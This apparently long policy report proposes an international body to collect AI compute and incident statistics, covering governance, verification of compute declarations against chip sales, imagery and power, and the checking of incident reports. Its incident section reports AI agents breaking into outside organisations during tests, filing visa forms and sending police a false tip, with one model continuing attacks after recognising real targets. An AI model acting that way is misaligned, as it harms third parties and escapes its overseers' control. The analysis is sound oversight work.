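| Who pays? | Governments and companies, by a fixed formula with a limit on each share | Rivals pay on the same terms | No payer can threaten to close the body |
| Who sets definitions? | The head, after public consultation; changes apply from the next year | They have time to adapt their records | Nobody can change a definition to rescue a bad result |
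| Who sees figures before release? | Each reporter sees its own; only the staff who need it see the total | They can correct mistakes, and rivals get no early look | Nobody can bargain over the total |
| How does the body announce revisions? | On fixed dates, with the old figure, the new one and the reason | A correction looks less like an attack | They can judge whether it was a concession |
| Who hears complaints? | A panel outside the secretariat, which publishes its decisions; staff can also go to it | They have an alternative to lobbying | They can challenge figures too |

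The rule on early access is reasonable even for a count of chips, because figures on AI compute could move the shares of chip makers. Rousse and Sévi found unusual trading before the release of American oil inventory figures. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank consider keeping its rankings inside the team until the report was final. If the Bank had done this in 2017, the president's aides would have learned of China's fall in the rankings too late to change it.

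Equal votes for reporters and users are a compromise between two worse systems. If votes followed shares of AI compute, five companies would control the body, since together they own 71 per cent of that compute by Epoch AI's estimate. If every country had one vote, users would have an overwhelming majority, because nearly all countries lack a frontier developer. The companies would then have little reason to join.

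Equal votes can also cause deadlock. If every decision needs a majority on both sides, either side can block it, and the board could spend years arguing about what counts as an AI chip. The board should therefore vote only on the budget, the work programme and senior appointments. Some members, such as the United States, will be both reporters and users, so the charter could treat any government that hosts a large share of the world's AI compute as a reporter.

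Funding needs similar limits. If the body cost $20 million a year and fees were proportional to ownership of compute, those five companies would pay $14.2 million, and losing one could force the body to dismiss staff. With a limit of 5 per cent each, they would pay at most $5 million in total. Governments and other members would have to provide the remaining $15 million, and some may refuse. They would still be worth asking, because a dominant funder invites accusations of bias, as the IEA found. A reserve equal to a year's spending would help the body survive the loss of a funder. The body should not sell advice to its reporters.

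### Four possible homes

The founders could place the body inside an existing institution, leave it to industry or create a new organisation:

| Home | Strongest case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A UN body | Almost every country has a voice, including the United States, China and those with no frontier developer | Companies have no vote, and staff may hesitate to contradict powerful members |
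| The OECD | It already has a reporting framework and an incident monitor | China and most other countries are not members |
| An industry body on the SAFE model | Its members have the information, understand it and can start quickly | Reporters would control what outsiders learn, and governments could only observe |
| A new organisation with equal seats | Neither reporters nor users could change the rules alone | It would begin with no staff, money or reporters |

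The case for the UN is strongest for countries that use AI systems but cannot build them. If a Kenyan ministry thinks the incident form leaves out the harm it sees, Kenya has a vote at the UN but none at the OECD or in SAFE. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen propose a Global AI Observatory that could be inside or outside the UN but should represent the whole world. They argue that it would benefit from a treaty but could start without one. Microsoft thinks treaties are harder to agree now than after the Second World War, and expects a web of formal and informal institutions to govern AI instead.

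The OECD could start sooner than a UN body, and its incident framework already has the European Commission's support. It has also worked with non-members before, including China, in the framework through which more than 140 countries and territories have negotiated corporate tax rules. But the OECD would have to give non-members real votes on AI data. Wallach and colleagues complained that the Global Partnership on AI, which has since merged with the OECD's work on AI, was controlled mainly by the interests of the G7, a group of rich democracies.

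An industry body has the best access to the engineers who know why an agent escaped, so it is a good place to learn from incidents. But it is a poor source of public statistics if the companies those statistics cover can also decide what to publish.

A new organisation would, in theory, suit both reporters and users best. Like AMIS, it could have its own governing group but use an existing organisation's offices and staff. The host would need to leave appointments and publication to the new body to avoid repeating the World Bank's problem.

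### Speed and legitimacy

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official, warns founders against starting with the companies and inviting everyone else later, citing ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. A 1998 US government paper led to its creation under private-sector leadership. Accascina, who contributed to that paper, thinks private leadership was a strength but that it was a mistake to assume accountability and international participation would be easy to add later. The US government did not give up its oversight role until 2016, nearly twenty years after the process began.

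He argues that the same could happen to SAFE, because by the end of a pilot its members will have settled the categories and procedures and will hold the accumulated evidence. He wants countries outside the leading AI markets to take part from the beginning. He also notes that the draft has no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation reporting and includes no international public institution. His UN career gives him a reason to favour such institutions, but he is right that governments would have no control over SAFE.

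One reply is that industry moves faster than governments. SAFE's draft appeared a week after its alliance formed, while governments took ten months to go from a G20 summit to launching AMIS, which was quick for them. Companies also have incidents to learn from now, and waiting would delay that. Accascina accepts much of this and wants SAFE to keep building while it adds outside members.

ICANN's history gives both sides some support. The internet kept working through years of argument over who should oversee it, so ICANN's founders could say they were right to start quickly. But a web address works even if the person typing it doesn't trust ICANN, while an incident count is useful only if people believe it. Changing the board later would not recover the incidents that the original reporting form left out. SAFE could still start quickly and avoid much of this risk by giving governments and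 customers half the votes on its definitions before the first company files a report.

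## How can reported compute figures be checked?

An independent head and a balanced board protect figures from interference, but they don't show whether a cloud operator that declares 70,000 chips really has 70,000. For that, the body needs evidence from somebody other than the operator. AI compute leaves plenty of it. A factory makes the chips, customs officers record them, builders put up a hall for them and a power company supplies the hall, all before anyone trains a model. If the declarations are honest, the quantities should roughly balance:

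chips made = chips installed + chips in transit or storage + chips retired or lost

work the installed chips could do = declared work + other work + idle time

The balance is rough partly because chips take time to install. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grows at the same rate and a chip takes three months to install, about a fifth of the computing power delivered so far is not yet running, even when no one is hiding chips.

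### Who else has a record

| Stage | Who holds a record besides the reporter | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Makers of memory and wafers | Which customer gets the finished chip |
| Sales | Chip designers, and the auditors of their accounts | Chips that the buyer resells |
| Shipments | Customs offices at both ends | Smuggled chips |
| Sites | Permit offices and satellite companies | Small sites, and who uses the chips |
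| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Power generated on site, and what the chips are doing |
| Training runs | The cloud operator, if the developer rents | Runs on the developer's own chips |

The early stages make good checkpoints because few companies carry them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) names TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, as the maker of the processors' silicon wafers. TSMC also joins the processors to their memory (packaging). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

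High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are better evidence than wafers because they are used almost entirely for AI. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, since phones and ordinary computers need it too. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies used nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory. If memory sales jumped and declared chip output did not, the chip designers would need to explain the difference. The body would still need to know which chip models they were making, because Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of this memory and the older H200 only 141.

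Chip sales can be estimated from company accounts. Epoch AI does this for Nvidia by dividing its revenue from AI hardware by average prices. Up to October 2025, this gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive had given totals, excluding China, of 4 million and 3 million. The Hopper estimate was therefore about 8 per cent too high and the Blackwell estimate 15 per cent too low. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but not in total computing power, because a Blackwell chip is much more powerful. The comparison was also not fully independent, since Epoch AI had adjusted some of its Hopper prices in light of the same disclosure.

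The chief executive said 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each one separately. If a reporting form didn't define "chips", a company could report the same hardware as either 3 million or 6 million.

Customs records let the body compare two countries' accounts of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries' trade figures often disagree for more ordinary reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country, so a gap like this justifies further investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

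### A worked example

Suppose an operator declares a site with 100 megawatts of computing power, which covers the servers and network equipment but not the cooling. It says that over 90 days it used the site for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The body assumes that each chip, with its share of the server, needs 1.4 kilowatts, that it can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that it achieves 40 per cent of this on average. Then:

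100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 = about 71,000 chips

71,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

2.9 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 million seconds = about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The declared run accounts for less than a quarter of that. The chips could have used the remaining 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, or they could have sat idle for some of the time. They could also have carried out an undeclared run above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The gap doesn't contradict the operator's report, but the body should ask what else the chips were doing.

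The arithmetic would also have exposed an exaggerated claim of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the site could do less than half that much computation.

Every assumption can be wrong, however:

| Assumption | Changed to | Possible work in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Site power of 100 megawatts | 71 to 140 megawatts | 1.6 to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.4 kilowatts per chip | 1.6 to 1.2 kilowatts | 1.9 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
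| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 40 per cent of peak | 30 to 50 per cent | 1.7 to 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips running for 90 days | 60 days | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| All of them | All low, or all high | 0.7 to 9.1 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure in the last row is 13 times the lowest. The declared run accounts for 72 per cent of the site's possible work at the low end of that range and less than 6 per cent at the high end. The errors are unlikely to all point in the same direction, but the body still could not accuse the operator of lying on this evidence.

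The body could narrow the range fastest by finding out which chips the site holds. The example's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is about half of the peak that Epoch AI gives for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's peak speed usually halves when the numbers double in length, so the example fits an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, although developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers.

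Real sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia 81,000 on 170 megawatts. If 100 megawatts held chips like those, at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak for 90 days, the results would be:

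| Chips like those at | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 100 megawatts | Possible work (FLOP) | Share explained by the declared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 2026 | 2.1 | 48,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 17% |
| Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 | 84,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 10% |
| Omaha, 2028 (projected) | 0.44 | 229,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 4% |

With the same electricity, the third site could do almost five times as much work as the first. A body that collected only megawatts would have little idea how much computing a country could do, and its estimates would get worse as operators replaced old chips. The form should therefore include the number of chips of each model as well as the power.

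### What nuclear inspectors do with a balance

The IAEA has checked declarations in this way for decades. The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to see whether the accounts are right. They then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the error would be 80 kilograms, or enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors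 therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

Chips, like nuclear fuel rods, are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector who is allowed into the building can count them exactly. Figures on AI compute have large errors mostly because nobody independent is allowed in.

Exact counts of declared material would not have been enough to reveal Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear research centre and checked the material Iraq had declared there. The weapons programme used other places, including other buildings at the same centre, so the accounts of declared material could balance perfectly without showing the secret work.

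In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to help inspectors detect undeclared nuclear work. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can test samples from surfaces and soil for traces of undeclared work.

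An AI data body is unlikely to get such access, at least at first, but it can work in the same order. It should first look for data centres independently and then check whether anyone has declared them, because checking only the forms it receives would repeat the inspectors' mistake in Iraq.

### How the methane observatory grades reports

Methane is a closer match, since the reporters are companies and the checkers have no power to enter. Oil and gas companies used to estimate their leaks mainly by counting valves, pumps and other equipment and multiplying by an average leak rate. The UN Environment Programme's International Methane Emissions Observatory collects better figures through the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), a voluntary reporting scheme that began in 2020. The scheme puts each figure on one of five levels according to how the company obtained it. A body for AI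 compute could do the same:

| Level | Methane | A possible version for AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One figure for an operation or a country | One chip total for each country |
| 2 | Figures for broad types of source | Totals for each chip model |
| 3 | Figures for detailed sources, using average leak rates | Chips at each site, with power calculated from specifications |
| 4 | Measurements or calculations specific to the company's equipment | Metered power and logged hours of chip use at each site |
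| 5 | Level 4, reconciled with a separate measurement of the whole site | Level 4, reconciled with an inspector's count or the utility's meter |

Unlike JODI's grades, these levels reward a company for finding out the true figure. A cautious company can also join at level 1 and improve from there.

About 150 companies, which produce roughly 40 per cent of the world's oil and gas, had joined OGMP 2.0 by late 2025. The scheme's weakness is the companies that haven't joined, but satellites can help because they detect large leaks whoever owns the well. However, governments and companies responded to only about 12 per cent of the observatory's satellite alerts, up from 1 per cent a year earlier, according to a 2025 count by the UN Environment Programme.

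Measurements can reveal large errors in calculated figures, even when companies report honestly. In *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) scaled up measurements taken at and around American sites and estimated emissions about 60 per cent above the US government's inventory. They thought the official methods probably missed leaks that occurred when equipment was not working normally. Calculations of AI compute from chip specifications could go wrong in a similar way, because a specification gives the chip's speed when everything works.

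### How well can outsiders estimate a site?

Epoch AI already produces something like the observatory's outside measurements. It finds data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images, looking for three things that distinguish them from warehouses: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Since nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, the cooling equipment gives away the power:

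computing power of the site = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

number of chips = computing power of the site ÷ (power of one chip × an allowance for the rest of the server and network)

Analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

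Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI reckons that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts would usually be between 71 and 140. It also reports that its cooling model gives between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other evidence, but it had tuned the model on the same data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. A data body could arrange a fairer test, on sites not used to tune the model, by asking a few operators for their metered power after Epoch AI had published its estimates.

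Analysts can also misread a picture. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. For the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

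Estimating chips from power is more of a problem, because Epoch AI often does not know which chips a site holds and infers them from its own estimates of what the owner has bought. Comparing the computing power at those sites with chip sales would therefore partly mean comparing Epoch AI's sales estimates with themselves. Power estimates from cooling equipment do not have this problem, so the body should make the comparison in megawatts wherever it can.

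The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which an operator disputing an estimate would want to know. A data body that publishes outside estimates beside reporters' figures should also release the image, the count of cooling units and the assumptions behind each estimate, so that the operator can point to any mistake.

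Even with these errors, imagery would probably catch Alder, the invented operator that left a new site with 80,000 chips out of its return. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips need 112 megawatts, and a building with that much cooling is easy to spot. An analyst could not tell from the image whether the site was "in operation" or still being tested, as Alder claimed when it excused the omission. But if the company had spread the chips over 20 rented halls of 5.6 megawatts each, an analyst might find none of them.

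Many chips are in places like that or in sites that Epoch AI has not yet found. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, in September 2026. The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most are in the United States. A gap between chips sold and chips found is therefore normal at present and does not show whether any one company is honest.

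### Checking what the chips did

None of this shows whether a site trained a new model or spent three months answering customers' questions. Researchers have proposed checking this through "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its declared jobs use up nearly all the work its chips could have done. If little is left over, no large secret run can have taken place on those chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a possible way to check reported compute figures. The operator declares its jobs, the verifier re-runs part of them to check whether they produce the claimed results, and the two add up the jobs that pass. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that this could be feasible in less than a year.

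The smaller the undeclared run a verifier wants to rule out, the more of the computation a site could have done the operator must account for. At the example's 100-megawatt site, the operator must account for at least 55 per cent to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 95 per cent to rule out one of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. For a site the size of New Carlisle, running for 90 days at 30 per cent of peak, the figures rise to 97 and 99.7 per cent, and no method now available is that accurate.

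Some proposed treaties would require even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects proposals for thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, above which international rules would apply. The site in the example could perform 10²¹ FLOP in 35 seconds and 10²⁴ in under ten hours. A quarterly balance could not detect runs that small. It could help with thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and above if the verifier had good figures for each large site.

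An operator's declared compute also has to count the same work as the figure it is checked against. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. An operator that leaves out these repeated calculations might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, the run in the worked example would have used 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and accounted for 34 per cent of the site's possible work rather than 23. Scholefield and colleagues note that people also disagree about whether a model's training compute should include later refinement and use, or only the initial training. The form should ask for compute with and without repeated calculations, and should list initial training, later refinement and use separately.

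Counting hours of chip use avoids some of the difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as one use for sensors placed outside the chips. The site in the example has about 154 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the declared run would take roughly 35 million, equivalent to 16,000 chips working the whole time. The verifier no longer needs to guess how efficiently the other chips worked.

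An operator could still understate how efficiently its declared run used the chips. If it claims 20 per cent of peak performance when the true figure was 40, the run appears to have used twice as many chip-hours as it did, which leaves enough to hide another run of the same size. Re-running a sample of the work is a good defence because it shows how long the job should take. But developers will be reluctant to allow this, because the verifier would need access to the model and its data, or at least to a secure place where both can run.

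*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a less intrusive version. Hardware features would let the operator prove facts about its jobs without revealing their contents. The operator could then combine these proofs into one statement, such as that no job in its data centres contributed to a run above a certain size. This would be ideal for a data body, but the millions of chips already installed were not built to do it, so for the next few years the body would have to rely on meters, logs and outside estimates.

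### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some chips are never truthfully declared because their holders are not supposed to have them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, in breach of US export controls, by the end of 2025. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate uses evidence from both ends of the trade. Court cases and press investigations into chips leaving legitimate channels suggest about 530,000, and evidence from sellers in China suggests about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at between 10 and 80 per cent. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says its study almost certainly undercounts diverted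 chips, because it covers only six months of government records and counts only chips mentioned in them.

A world balance would not reveal these chips, because they make up roughly 3 per cent of the global stock and Epoch AI's sales estimates can be wrong by about 50 per cent. A balance for a single buyer is much more likely to reveal them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only some 86,000 at its sites. Press reports have raised the possibility that the missing 50,000 went to China. Nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

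Power capacity can expose a similar mismatch. US prosecutors allege that servers worth about $2.5 billion, supposedly meant for Thailand, went to China instead. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that, according to officials, Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer, OBON, lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space it needed. That figure is about right, since Epoch AI estimates that the case involved some 80,000 chips, which would need 112 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

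Nvidia rejected the criticism, saying that a start-up's growth plan was an opportunity rather than a "red flag", and that owning servers helps a young company raise money and obtain space. That is a fair reason not to condemn a company for buying chips before it has a building, but a weaker one for not asking where the chips are six months later. A data body that received both sales and site figures could ask this routinely.

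Renting causes a different problem, because correct counts of who owns chips can still mislead readers about who uses them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* covers only ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset that estimates how much compute each developer uses, but rental deals for particular sites are often secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, the dataset lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively.

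In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take them home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). On that account no chip crossed a border, so customs records, satellite images and the operator's declaration could all show the same number of chips in Malaysia. A table of compute by country would count those chips as Malaysia's even though a Chinese company was using them. The body would have to ask operators who rents their chips, and some operators may know only the name of an intermediary.

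## How can anyone tell whether incident reports are true and complete?

A hidden data centre still needs cooling and a power line. An AI agent that gets into somebody else's website may leave its clearest traces in its developer's own records, so outsiders often depend on the developer to search those records and report what it finds. The best-known incidents of 2026 came out like this:

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Who spoke first |
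|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | No date given | September | Anthropic |
| Other Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Claude models file 20 US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic, to the State Department |
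| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | 10 September | September | OpenAI, to the government |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face already knew | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic, to the police |
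| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | No date given | No date given | No date given | After nearly two months | A newspaper, which asked Google about it |

Of the organisations that AI agents entered, only Hugging Face seems to have detected the intrusion by itself. OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage give the dates of the attack and of Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had detected anything.

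The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police also knew nothing until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* says the police publicly criticised Anthropic a few hours before the company released its own report. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public about Gemini only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

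Reports differ on the year the models filed most of the visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which cites Anthropic and the Washington Post, dates them to August 2026. If the later date is right, as seems likely, the models filed these forms after Anthropic had disclosed its first three break-ins. By October, Anthropic had cut off the live internet for some high-risk tests and hacking tests, and it extended the ban to all its internal tests only after that.

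### Slow to find, slow to tell

Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a developer discovers an incident, so they don't limit how long it can go unnoticed. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had broken into, but the earliest of those break-ins had gone unnoticed since April. The false murder tip to police went undiscovered for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell them. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes the police as calling the delay "unacceptable".

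OpenAI was slower to report the Australian breach once it knew, finding it in August and reporting it on 10 September by email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the company now promises to tell affected organisations as soon as it is confident that an incident happened. OpenAI has not accepted a deadline. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to hear immediately.

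That is a real difference, but Wei and Heim's suggestion, an early notice that the developer amends later, would suit both. The reporting form should have separate fields for the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice. A deadline that runs from discovery puts no pressure on a developer that isn't looking for incidents, but the gap between event and discovery would show users which developers look hardest.

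### How an honest report can be wrong

Anthropic's break-ins are unusually well documented, but its first account of them was incomplete and partly wrong. In July it searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic explained in a later assessment that this search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the January break-in.

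The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring but doesn't prove there were no more. A scan with a 70 per cent chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan. A data body could ask for a harder test, in which an outsider plants 50 artificial incidents among the transcripts and counts how many the developer finds.

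Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. Somebody had left internet access on, and the models, which had been told they were offline, treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

Its researchers had by then rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, but in most of the reruns that model kept attacking.

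None of this makes the July report dishonest, since Anthropic published it a week after starting its review and said that details might change. But a database that had recorded "operational failure" as the cause would have misled its users. The form should therefore separate what happened from why, and the body should keep every version of the explanation.

### What pilots tell NASA

American aviation has the best-known scheme for getting people to admit mistakes, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have good reason not to report their mistakes to it. The FAA therefore had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run ASRS. Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard among voluntary systems and credit this separation, the protection it gives reporters, and the FAA's decision to involve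 the industry early in the design.

NASA removes identifying details from the aviation safety reports it receives. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, though the FAA may still record the violation.

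ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, but nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. Filing is voluntary, two members of a crew may report the same event, and many reports concern hazards or near misses. The immunity also gives a pilot who broke a rule more reason to report than one who saw a confusing runway sign. Reports could double because flying became more dangerous, because there were twice as many flights, or because an airline reminded its crews that they could report safely.

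The scheme is hard to copy. NASA also runs a version for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since developers compete hard and already share little about their models. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions. An AI data body could still copy the scheme's separation from the regulator, which costs little and might persuade individual engineers to report even if their employers held back.

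### From counts to rates

AI incidents raise the same problem. A developer's total can rise because it reports more openly, because its AI is used more, or because its AI is more dangerous. To tell these apart, the body needs a denominator, which is a measure of the activity that could have produced an incident. Agent-hours would work well, where one agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour.

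Here are two years of reports from an invented developer:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 30 |
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 6 | 3 |
| Share of agent-hours the developer searched | 25% | 50% |
| Incidents per million agent-hours searched | 24 | 6 |

The count rose by 150 per cent, which would look bad in a headline, but the rate per agent-hour halved. The last row shows a larger improvement because the developer searched more of its records in the second year. That row is fair only if the records the developer searched were typical. A developer that first searches the records of its riskiest tests, as Anthropic did, will find more incidents per agent-hour there than in its other records.

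Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on how incidents are counted and which runs are included. Its July search found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 runs. But one of those incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so six runs went wrong, or one in 23,500. The later search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. This is about 2,500 times lower than the July incident rate, but it doesn't mean the models became that much safer, because most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so a break-in was never possible in them.

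The body should ask for agent-hours by type of use (training, testing, internal work and customers' work) and by whether the agent could reach the internet. Hours are a better unit than runs, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, while a routine task may take minutes. Hours are still imperfect, because a faster model does more in each one. An agent that starts ten helpers should count as eleven agents.

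The numerator also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. Anthropic's visa forms could be one incident because the same kind of test produced them, two because they came in May and August, or twenty. Any of these would work as long as every developer counts the same way.

### Estimating what nobody reported

A rate still leaves out incidents that never reached the body. Aviation researchers have estimated such gaps. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

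With two lists of AI incidents, a body could make a rough estimate of its own. Suppose that a developer reports 40 incidents, and outsiders working separately find 20 incidents involving the same developer. Eight are on both lists. The developer reported 8 of the outsiders' 20, or 40 per cent. If it also reported 40 per cent of all its incidents, there must have been 100:

total = developer's list × outsiders' list ÷ incidents on both lists = 40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100

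The two lists together contain 40 + 20 − 8 = 52 different incidents, so about 48 are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident;
- the body can tell when two reports describe the same event;
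- an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second;
- on at least one of the lists, every incident had the same chance of appearing.

Even when all of these hold, small numbers make the result uncertain. With 6 matches instead of 8, the estimate would be 133, and with 10 it would be 80.

The last two assumptions are doubtful for AI incidents, because an agent that crashes a popular website is likely to come to everyone's attention and one that quietly copies a file may come to nobody's. Suppose that there were really 280 incidents, of which 20 were conspicuous:

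| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 20 | 260 | 280 |
| Developer reports | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Outsiders find | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| On both lists | 7 | 1 | 8 |
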